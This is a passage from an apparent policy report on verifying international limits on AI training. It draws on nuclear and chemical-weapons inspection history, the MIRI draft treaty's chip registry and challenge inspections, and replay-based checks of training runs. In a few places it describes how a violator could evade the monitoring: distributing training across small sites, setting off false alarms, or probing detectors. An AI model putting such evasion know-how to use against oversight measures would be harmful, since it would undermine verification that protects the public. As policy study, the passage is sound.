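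The two arguments apply to different kinds of evidence. Baker's optimism is reasonable for replay, if someone can build a cluster that both sides trust, because a pass or fail result contains only one bit of information, however it is analyzed. Daley's warning applies to sensors, network taps, staff interviews and visits, all of which produce rich records. Old sensor data become more revealing as analysis improves, unlike a New START inspector's warhead count from 2012. An inspector may keep a power trace that today shows only that a chip was training a model, and in five years that trace might show how large the model was or how its designers had arranged it.

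An agreement could slow this down by giving inspectors the coarsest data they need. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two power readings a second to find simulated training runs, while Kimpson's monitor for recognising declared work took about 200,000 a second. The inspector could have the slow readings routinely, and an information barrier could process the fast ones and report only an alarm. The chemical convention's ban on keeping irrelevant material suggests a second rule, under which both sides would delete raw recordings after a fixed time. That would make later suspicions harder to investigate, so the parties would have to decide how long to keep the recordings.

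### What a leak would cost

Baker's comparison with nuclear secrets also depends on how much a developer has to lose. The nuclear secrets were valuable, but each was only one part of what a rival needed. A spy who learned the shape of a Soviet warhead still had no plutonium, missile or factory. A competitor who saw Brazil's magnetic bearings would have had to design and build thousands of centrifuges to benefit from them.

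Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product and, with enough suitable chips, can run it the same day without repeating the training or understanding how it worked. For a trillion-weight model, the file is about two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can copy in under half an hour. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards against misuse, and the developer could not recall the copy and might never learn that it existed.

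In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the maximum access that a developer's government can safely allow. The need for secrecy may also outlast the inspection, since the methods and data used for one model are often reused for the next.

A model loses its value faster than a warhead design does, because developers replace their best models within months. Because inspectors can replay a committed transcript long after a run ends, a developer might ask them to wait until it has released a successor. A leak would then do the developer much less harm. But the inspectors would learn of a violation only after the forbidden model had been in use for most of a year. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month.

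## Undeclared activity and challenge inspections

Sampling cannot reveal a training run that the developer left off its list, however many declared segments inspectors replay. Nuclear inspectors found in Iraq that this gap could be serious.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear facilities. The extent of the programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission gained much wider access. The agency's annual inspections had left the programme "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) recounts that some of the work even took place at sites the inspectors visited, in buildings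 next to the ones they were inspecting.

The standard safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state, but it essentially limited inspectors to certain points inside declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the country. They ordinarily had no right to inspect even a neighbouring site. The agreement did allow "special inspections" elsewhere, but in practice, as Baker explains, the agency considered these appropriate only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, and it had few ways to find such evidence itself.

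Experts offer several explanations for why the negotiators left this gap. One is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, although Baker notes that the experts cite little evidence for this. If the negotiators did expect it, Iraq showed that they had relied too heavily on those agencies.

### Wider declarations and wider access

The agency's members took six years to agree on a remedy. They made some changes at once under the existing rules, such as requiring states to report the designs of new plants earlier. Other changes needed new legal authority, so the agency drafted a model agreement in 1996. A committee negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the governing board approved the result, the Additional Protocol, that May.

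A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. The list includes every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, closed nuclear facilities, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. The samples are usually dust wiped from surfaces, which may contain microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped.

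A longer list of required declarations is useful even if a state lies, because omitting a centrifuge workshop it had a duty to declare is itself suspicious. Without that duty, the state could explain the workshop as ordinary engineering.

The protocol was also a compromise with states that wanted to limit the burden on their industries. Its lists of reportable equipment contain only items specially made for nuclear use. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of such equipment and that inspectors verify the reports, but the final text requires reports only of exports, with no systematic verification. States can also decline to sign. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol and 129 had one in force, according to the Congressional Research Service.

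Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement partly to American leadership and partly to the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Iraq, which had just lost a war, had no influence on the talks.

### What completeness took in South Africa

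The IAEA first had to check a whole country's declaration for completeness after South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991. Until then, the agency had tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete and had checked only whether it was correct. For South Africa, the agency's members asked it to verify that nothing was missing.

South Africa's report didn't mention that the country had built six nuclear bombs and the core of a seventh. The country had secretly dismantled them and returned the last of their uranium to the civilian atomic energy corporation ten days before the agreement took effect. In 1992 the inspectors reported finding no evidence that the list of facilities or materials was incomplete. But their calculations of how much uranium-235 had entered and left two enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons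 programme in March 1993.

The inspectors then had to work out how much bomb-grade uranium the country could have made. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they went through many thousands of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant, including records from when it was shut down. They also studied technical reports on chemical losses, peculiar to that plant, that had reduced its output. They concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the country's declaration. By September 1993 the agency had sent 22 missions to the country and carried out more than 150 inspections.

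The weapons programme had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received, because its managers regarded these as ordinary metals. South Africa had also destroyed most of the classified documents. The agency could say only that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the agency first included South Africa among the states where it had found no indication of undeclared material or activities in its statement for 2010, when the agreement was 19 years old.

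This was a favourable case, because the government had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it. It let inspectors into every site they asked to see, including some it hadn't listed. The IAEA concluded that no agency can effectively assess whether a state's declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from that state.

### Which systems missed violations

Baker's 2023 review of nuclear verification allows a comparison between systems that looked for undeclared activity and systems that mostly did not:

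| System | Known failures | How far events have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IAEA safeguards alone | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea | Repeatedly |
| Standard safeguards with the Additional Protocol | None of importance | Barely; inspectors detected some undeclared activities in Iran |
| INF Treaty, START I and New START | None of importance | One alleged serious secret violation, a Russian missile |
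| Test-ban sensors | None of importance | Detected all six of North Korea's known tests |

Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under standard safeguards. The inspections of declared plants probably worked well enough that states seeking a bomb built other plants instead. A successful replay scheme might likewise lead violators to use undeclared data centres.

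Inspectors also depend heavily on other people's information. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In three, it began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the Security Council had given it exceptional powers after the war. Even with the Additional Protocol, the agency can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

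American and Russian inspectors went only to declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a missile that Russia had begun developing about five years earlier. Baker tentatively considers this adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

### How a challenge inspection works

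Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The treaty encourages but does not require members to first ask the suspected state for an explanation, which that state must give within ten days.

A state requesting an inspection sends its demand to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The requesting state must say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspected state must be told.

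The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, and neither state involved may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members vote for it, abstain or are absent. Preparations continue during the 12 hours.

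The verification annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rest of the timetable:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after landing |
| The team reaches the boundary | 36 hours after landing |
| The two sides agree on a boundary, or the host's version becomes final | 72 hours after the team reaches it |
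| The host gives access to the site | 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to its office |

The host can propose a different boundary for the site, but it must contain the whole area that the requesting state asked for. Proposing a larger boundary gains the host time and keeps inspectors farther away at first. If the host uses all the time allowed, it can wait five days after learning the location before letting inspectors in. The rules for declared facilities require much faster access.

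The treaty requires the host to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's landing, to stop it from using those days to remove evidence. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits themselves and can inspect departing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars. This limit may be tolerable when they are looking for tonnes of nerve agent, but it would let someone drive away with a trained model on a few disks.

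Inside, the inspection team and the host negotiate access room by room under the managed-access rules. The requesting state can also send an observer. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. That report also gives the team's factual findings and its assessment of how well the host cooperated. The council then decides whether anyone broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did, the council can consider making it pay some of the inspection's cost.

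### How Washington narrowed its own proposal

The long timetable and the boundary rules exist because the United States retreated from an earlier proposal. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft convention in Geneva that would have opened government-owned and government-controlled sites to inspectors at 24 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. People called this "anywhere, anytime" inspection. The United States could offer it at little risk as long as the Soviet Union was certain to reject it.

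In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. American officials then had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, and they had second thoughts, as they had in the INF talks that year. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets, and the US Constitution restricts searches of private property.

In July 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed a narrower plan that gave the host more time and more control over what inspectors could see. Britain's practice inspections had shown that a host could prepare even a very sensitive site for visitors. The final treaty kept the rule that a state can't refuse an inspection, but softened it with managed access.

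American negotiators worried less about secrecy when they thought of themselves mainly as the inspectors. Governments that propose AI inspections may also grow more concerned about secrecy, since a government that calls for access to a rival's data centres will have to open its own.

### A vote to stop, or a vote to start

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide sensor network, a procedure for consultation and clarification, and on-site inspections at members' request (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). It reverses the chemical convention's voting rule, so an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council voted for it.

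Suppose a third of each council supports the accuser, a third supports the accused, and a third abstains. The chemical inspection goes ahead because blocking it would take three-quarters of the council. The nuclear inspection does not, because its supporters have only 17 of the 30 votes they need. In effect, abstaining helps the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the nuclear one.

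Requiring a vote to approve an inspection is easier to defend for a test ban than for chemical weapons. Sensors record an explosion within minutes, and every member can see the data before voting. A secret chemical store produces no such signal, so the only evidence may be one government's intelligence, which other council members can't check. Nobody knows how the test-ban rule would work in practice, because the treaty has not entered into force.

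### Why nobody has asked for one

The Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for challenge inspections appears very strong as written, but as of 2026, 29 years after the convention took effect, no member is publicly known to have requested one. Governments have still suspected violations. In November 2018, the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, told its members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs with chemicals and was trying to obtain banned munitions, according to Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018).

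The United States was willing to make that accusation against Iran in front of the whole organisation, which counts against the most common explanation, that a challenge is too hostile an act. A formal demand might still have caused more diplomatic trouble than a speech, particularly if other states saw it as the start of a campaign of accusations and began making their own. It would also have required the United States to put its evidence in writing, which could have exposed its sources.

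A requesting state also risks an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is illegal, but the host has several days to clean up, so inspectors would find proof at an illegal site only half the time. The inspection would then find nothing 60 per cent of the time. The government should still think it 67 per cent likely that the site was illegal, but the accused state would have an international report with no proof against it. If the suspicion was wrong, the council would also review the accuser's request for abuse.

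Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But a patron could hardly have stopped an inspection in the council, because blocking it required 31 votes. Its protection would have mattered more through pressure on the accuser, or after the inspection, when members had to decide what to do about the findings.

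Another possibility is that the threat of a challenge has deterred violations. This is hard to rule out, because nobody can count violations that never happened, but Syria shows that any deterrent effect had limits. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. It also questions whether one of the targets was a sensible choice, which an inspection might have settled.

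Syria's declaration was incomplete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities worked with inspectors. In January 2026 an OPCW team visited a military base holding undeclared items, some of which Syria might have had to declare as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by May inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at undeclared locations elsewhere in the country. As in South Africa, inspectors made this progress after a government decided to help them.

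The fear of finding nothing seems to explain the most, since it applies to both Iran and Syria and does not depend on the accuser being timid. It is also the easiest to address through treaty design, by shortening the time a host has to remove evidence. But governments rarely publish their reasons for not acting, so any ranking of these explanations is partly guesswork.

### Counting every chip

An AI agreement would do better to rely on challenge inspections as little as possible and to establish from the start where the chips are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States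 and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and the monitoring of those above 10^22.

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters of AI chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s and bring them into declared facilities. It would register the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of them would require 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body. The threshold is 16 H100s because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the banned level.

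A register written by the inspected party has the same weakness as any other declaration, so the draft would also have inspectors track new chips from the factory to installation in a declared facility. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China's growing domestic industry would need separate monitoring.

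The inspectors could then balance the books:

missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips certified as destroyed

Chips come in whole numbers, so counting them avoids the measurement errors that affect plutonium accounting. The draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, because an owner could otherwise move good chips to a secret site and report them as broken.

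The main uncertainty is about chips sold before the agreement. Inspectors would have to reconstruct their history from sales records, shipping documents and interviews, much as they reconstructed the output of South Africa's enrichment plant. If the world has 10 million H100s when the register opens and inspectors trace 99 per cent of them, 100,000 will remain untraced. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in seven hours.

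To do that, somebody would have to gather, power and cool the missing chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A violator could therefore try to spread one training run over many small sites, which is why the draft also bans research into that kind of training. If such methods improved enough, a registry that missed 1 per cent of the chips would give much less assurance.

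The registry would also face the Additional Protocol's problem with dual-use equipment. Under the draft, states would need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips and notice when someone assembles them into a cluster. Stricter tracking would catch more of these clusters but burden many owners who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

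The MIRI draft includes challenge inspections, modeled on the chemical convention, for suspicions that the registry can't settle. Once the draft's Executive Council had called for an inspection, the country concerned would have to give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it, including private cars. Each country would accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

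The shorter deadline matters because a developer can erase its training data and model in minutes, whereas traces of nuclear material may remain in the dust at a site for years. But if the agreement requires every large cluster to be declared, inspectors can establish a violation by finding an undeclared cluster, without proving what its chips were doing. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes in total, which would be hard to remove in a day while the gates are being watched.

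However, the draft differs from the chemical convention on the most important point, because an inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the suspected country takes part in that decision, as the text appears to allow, each could block any inspection on its own territory. The requesting and inspected countries would also both have to approve the inspectors. The procedure could work well against a third country that both powers suspected, but inspections between the two of them would be voluntary. That is weaker than the test-ban treaty, which requires a positive vote to approve an inspection.

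Scher and colleagues partly make up for this in other ways. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum, which might produce some of the kinds of tips the IAEA gets from intelligence agencies. The draft also allows countries to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort. But if an inspection were blocked, countries would have few options between diplomatic protest and force.

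No voting rule can solve this in a council of two. Either the council would need enough other members to outvote the accused country, or each power would need a fixed number of inspections it could demand without a vote. New START set such a quota, but only for declared bases. A small quota for undeclared sites would be new between these powers, and each would want to know how the other's inspectors might use it to spy.

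### Alarms that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computation should automatically trigger challenge inspections, so that verification would no longer depend on a government's willingness to make an accusation. A new inspectorate would look for these patterns through a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports, the use of cloud services and, where companies agree, the operation of their computers. The proposal grew out of a two-day research event that the Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

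A study of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This supports the monitoring network, since inspectorates have long experience with cameras and sensors. It does not settle whether an alarm alone should be enough to send inspectors into a country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers, and whether the scheme works could depend on the false-alarm rate.

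If the network monitors 2,000 honest data centres and governments will tolerate a total of 20 unnecessary inspections a year, each data centre can set off a false alarm only once in 100 years on average. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated power-meter detector had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period. If every such alarm counted separately, one honest data centre would produce about three a day, more than 100,000 times too many. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by combining readings over days and from several kinds of sensor. A stricter threshold would also reduce them, but it would miss more real violations.

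In a better design, an alarm would first trigger a check that takes less effort than a visit. Baker compares this to pooling many people's samples to test for a disease, then testing individuals more precisely if the pooled sample is positive. If each of the 2,000 data centres sets off one false alarm a year, and the owners' records explain 95 per cent of them, 100 alarms remain. If replaying some of the work explains 90 per cent of those, inspectors have to make ten visits. The drawback is that a violator gets two chances to avoid a visit. If it has a 30 per cent chance of passing the records check and a 20 per cent chance of passing the replay, an alarm leads to a visit only 56 per cent of the time.

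A moderate number of false alarms might make inspections easier to accept, because a query wouldn't look like an accusation if dozens of honest companies received one every year. But a violator could set off false alarms at honest sites to use up the inspectors' time, and it could experiment at its own declared sites to learn which activities don't trigger an alarm.

The more basic difficulty is that an undeclared data centre has no treaty sensors in it. The network would have to detect it from outside, largely through electricity and trade data that the suspected state's own utilities and customs officers supply. Automatic triggers therefore suit declared sites much better than secret ones, which are the main reason for having challenge inspections. For secret sites, the best lead will often still be a tip from a spy or an employee.

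Under the Additional Protocol, however, an intelligence agency can privately tell the IAEA about a suspicious place instead of making a public accusation, and the IAEA then asks for access in its own name. Baker finds that these visits face a much lower political barrier than special inspections do. An AI inspectorate could work the same way. Its director would decide whether a tip or an alarm justified a visit, and a large majority of member states could block the visit. The director would be under heavy pressure in a case involving the United States or China, but no government would have to make the accusation alone.

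## Disputed findings: from an anomaly to a judgment

An inspector will eventually get a result that does not match the declaration. Most such results have innocent causes, so someone has to decide when no innocent explanation is plausible any longer. In the nuclear cases, that decision has depended more on how the accused state responded when inspectors asked about the result than on the result itself.

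### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first report, that May, it declared a small amount of plutonium. Its officials said workers had separated it in 1990, in a single operation, from damaged fuel rods from a reactor at Nyongbyon.

Reprocessing used fuel yields both plutonium and liquid waste, and the isotopes in each depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore match. IAEA inspectors sampled both, and inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that the inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared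 the plutonium and waste to gloves from different pairs in a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Blix told the council that first reports often contain mistakes, which closer investigation normally clears up. The agency therefore spent about seven months on questions, extra samples and informal requests before it made a formal demand. In September, North Korea let two officials see a building that appeared to have one storey and to hold military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed that someone had covered a second likely waste store with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees during the autumn. It made sense to look for waste because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger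 than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Blix first asked to visit the two sites under North Korea's earlier invitation to see any site, declared or not. This seemed less dramatic than demanding a special inspection, which the agency had never done at an undeclared site. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples, that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection, and that it would discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

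After the informal approach failed, events moved quickly:

| Date in 1993 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The agency formally requests a special inspection of both sites |
| 25 February | Its Board of Governors calls for access and asks Blix to report within a month |
| 10 March | North Korea puts off the inspectors, citing an American and South Korean military exercise |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
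| 19 March | Blix warns that he will report non-compliance if inspectors do not get access |
| 1 April | The board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |

The board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and adopted its February resolution without a vote. On 1 April it found that North Korea was in non-compliance because it had denied access, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had diverted anything, so its members did not have to agree on what the isotopes proved. They had to agree only that North Korea had refused an inspection it was obliged to accept. The safeguards agreement also let the board demand access that it considered "essential and urgent" without waiting for the dispute-settlement procedure.

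The finding came 51 days after the formal request, but it did not get inspectors into the two sites. On 11 May the Security Council adopted a resolution by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. The resolution imposed no sanctions. In March 1994 North Korea again kept inspectors from doing agreed work, this time at the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA. Two months later North Korea was unloading the reactor's fuel. Blix warned that the chance to set aside rods for later measurement would "be lost within days", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Measuring them could have shown how the reactor had run in earlier years, and so how much plutonium it had made.

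### Twenty-four days for Iran

North Korea could prolong the talks because they had no deadline. The Additional Protocol did not fully solve this problem, because it sets no deadline for settling a dispute when a state claims it cannot provide access.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union added one. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work at an undeclared place, it first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. This stage had no time limit. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and the clock started. The text, which the UN Security Council (2016) reproduces, then allowed:

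- 14 days for Iran and the agency to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern;
- 7 days for the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, to advise on what Iran had to do;
- 3 days for Iran to do it.

The Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) allowed a total of 24 days to resolve a dispute over access. The deal's commission normally worked by consensus, but decisions on access needed only five of its eight members, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The JCPOA's *Annex IV* required the commission to meet within three days of a request and made its work confidential. It set no quorum requirement, so members could not block a decision by staying away.

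As INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out, only the IAEA could start the process. This protected Iran from repeated demands by hostile governments, but a government with good intelligence had to persuade the agency first. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the commission's voting rule still required five votes, so the four remaining Western members needed Russia or China to join them.

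The deal no longer operates, and inspections in Iran have largely stopped. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel's bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

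By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, a year after that partial return, the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. The agency has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

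The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, citing IAEA head Rafael Grossi's view that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The bombing was a good explanation for the disruption in the first weeks, but it is a weaker one 17 months later. Iran still has an obvious reason not to show a board that includes the United States which parts of its programme survived. Treating refusal as a breach works best when the inspected party has no such excuse, and an AI agreement that permitted attacks on suspected data centres, as MIRI's draft does, would give it one.

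### Commissions without a vote

Washington and Moscow never gave anyone else the power to judge compliance with their missile treaties. Under the INF Treaty, representatives of the two sides discussed compliance in a Special Verification Commission and could settle a question only by agreement.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to inspect the other's equipment. The treaty's commission could not resolve the accusations, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

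Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should take such concerns to their commissions early and, where possible, confidentially, because governments find it much harder to change position once a dispute is public. This advice is sensible, but the INF case offers little evidence that following it would have been enough. American officials had raised the missile privately with Russia in 2013 and made no progress. A private meeting is more likely to help when the accused side has made an honest mistake or can still drop a violation without admitting to it. The parties also need some way to establish the facts, and the INF commission no longer had one.

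New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. It then postponed a session of the commission due to begin in Cairo that November. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and for failing to meet in the commission on time. Three weeks later, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, but no board or court could decide which side was right.

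As with North Korea, the finding was about refusal, so the United States did not have to prove that Russia had too many warheads. But it was one party's finding against the other, and its only consequences were those the United States could impose itself, such as withholding its own data.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss reports of a handshake agreement to stay within the limits for six months, with no verification or agreed definitions. Lewis points out that without a treaty each side can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. Russia, for example, can call its Oreshnik missile intercontinental or intermediate-range, whichever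 suits it. Under such an arrangement, the two sides could not agree on what counts as an anomaly. By December there were still no negotiations on a successor.

### Who decides

The regimes differ most in whether the accused state can block a judgment:

| Regime | Who judges | What a decision requires | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and New START | A commission of the two parties | Both must agree | Yes |
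| Iran deal, on access | A commission of eight | Consensus or five votes | Only with three allies |
| IAEA safeguards | A board of 35 states | Usually a majority | No |
| Referral from the IAEA | The UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, if it or an ally is a permanent member |

(The chemical convention's council is a further variant, since it votes on whether to stop an inspection rather than whether to start one.)

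A majority vote settles more disputes, but a state will accept one only if it expects to be in the majority sometimes or wants something else from the deal, as Iran wanted relief from sanctions. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on their most valuable technology. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so referring a dispute between them to the Council would achieve little. Each would probably judge the other's compliance for itself, as Washington and Moscow did.

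That makes the earlier stages more important, because governments have less room to invent their own versions of what happened once a shared procedure has established it. The nuclear cases suggest that such a procedure should have deadlines, and that missing one should count as a breach whether or not the original suspicion was correct. The procedure should begin in private but protect the evidence from the first day, because at Nyongbyon a waste store was being buried while the agency was still asking questions.

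### When a replay does not match

The first odd result under an AI agreement will probably be a declared segment that fails its replay. This will happen even to honest developers. Baker and colleagues list reasons two runs of a finished model can disagree, and most of them also apply to training. Rounding can differ between runs, and the software may use random numbers that nobody recorded. In some models, the parts that process one piece of text depend on what else is in the same batch. The hardware also occasionally makes an error.

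Hardware errors are rare for any one chip, but a segment uses many chips. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to 30. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, each of the 10,000 segments takes 10,800 chip-hours, and replaying it takes another 10,800. At the higher rate, an error would affect either the original computation or the replay for about one segment in 1,500. Chips correct many of these errors automatically, and others would be too small to matter, so this figure is only an indication of scale.

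Suppose that, for all these reasons together, an honest segment fails once in 1,000 replays. If a is this failure rate and n is the number of segments the inspector checks, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

With 300 replays, this is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the failure rate and the size of the sample:

| Honest failure rate | 30 replays | 300 replays | 3,000 replays |
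|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If 1 in 1,000 replays of honest runs failed, an inspectorate that checked 20 such runs a year, with 300 replays each, should expect about six failures a year. The agreement would not last long if each failure led to a public accusation.

The IAEA faces the same choice when it decides how large a gap in the plutonium accounts should raise an alarm. According to its safeguards glossary, it usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, to limit the false anomalies its inspectors must investigate. That figure applies to a whole test, such as one material balance. To keep the probability of any false alarm across all 300 replays at 5 per cent, honest segments could fail only about once in 5,850 replays.

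An inspector could reduce false alarms by widening the tolerance, but this would also help a forger. It is better to accept more alarms at first and repeat the failed replays. An honest segment that fails at random once in 1,000 replays will fail twice in a row only once in a million. A repeat in the example would occupy the 500-chip trusted cluster for 22 hours and cost about $22,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Nuclear inspectors have no such cheap repeat test. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to some ambiguous findings by having the plant's whole inventory established again, which is slow and expensive. An AI inspectorate could therefore tolerate a higher rate of first alarms than the IAEA does.

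### What the pattern of failures reveals

Repeating a replay removes only random errors. An honest segment will fail every time if the cluster has the wrong software or the developer saved a damaged checkpoint. These causes leave different patterns:

| Cause | What the inspector sees | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
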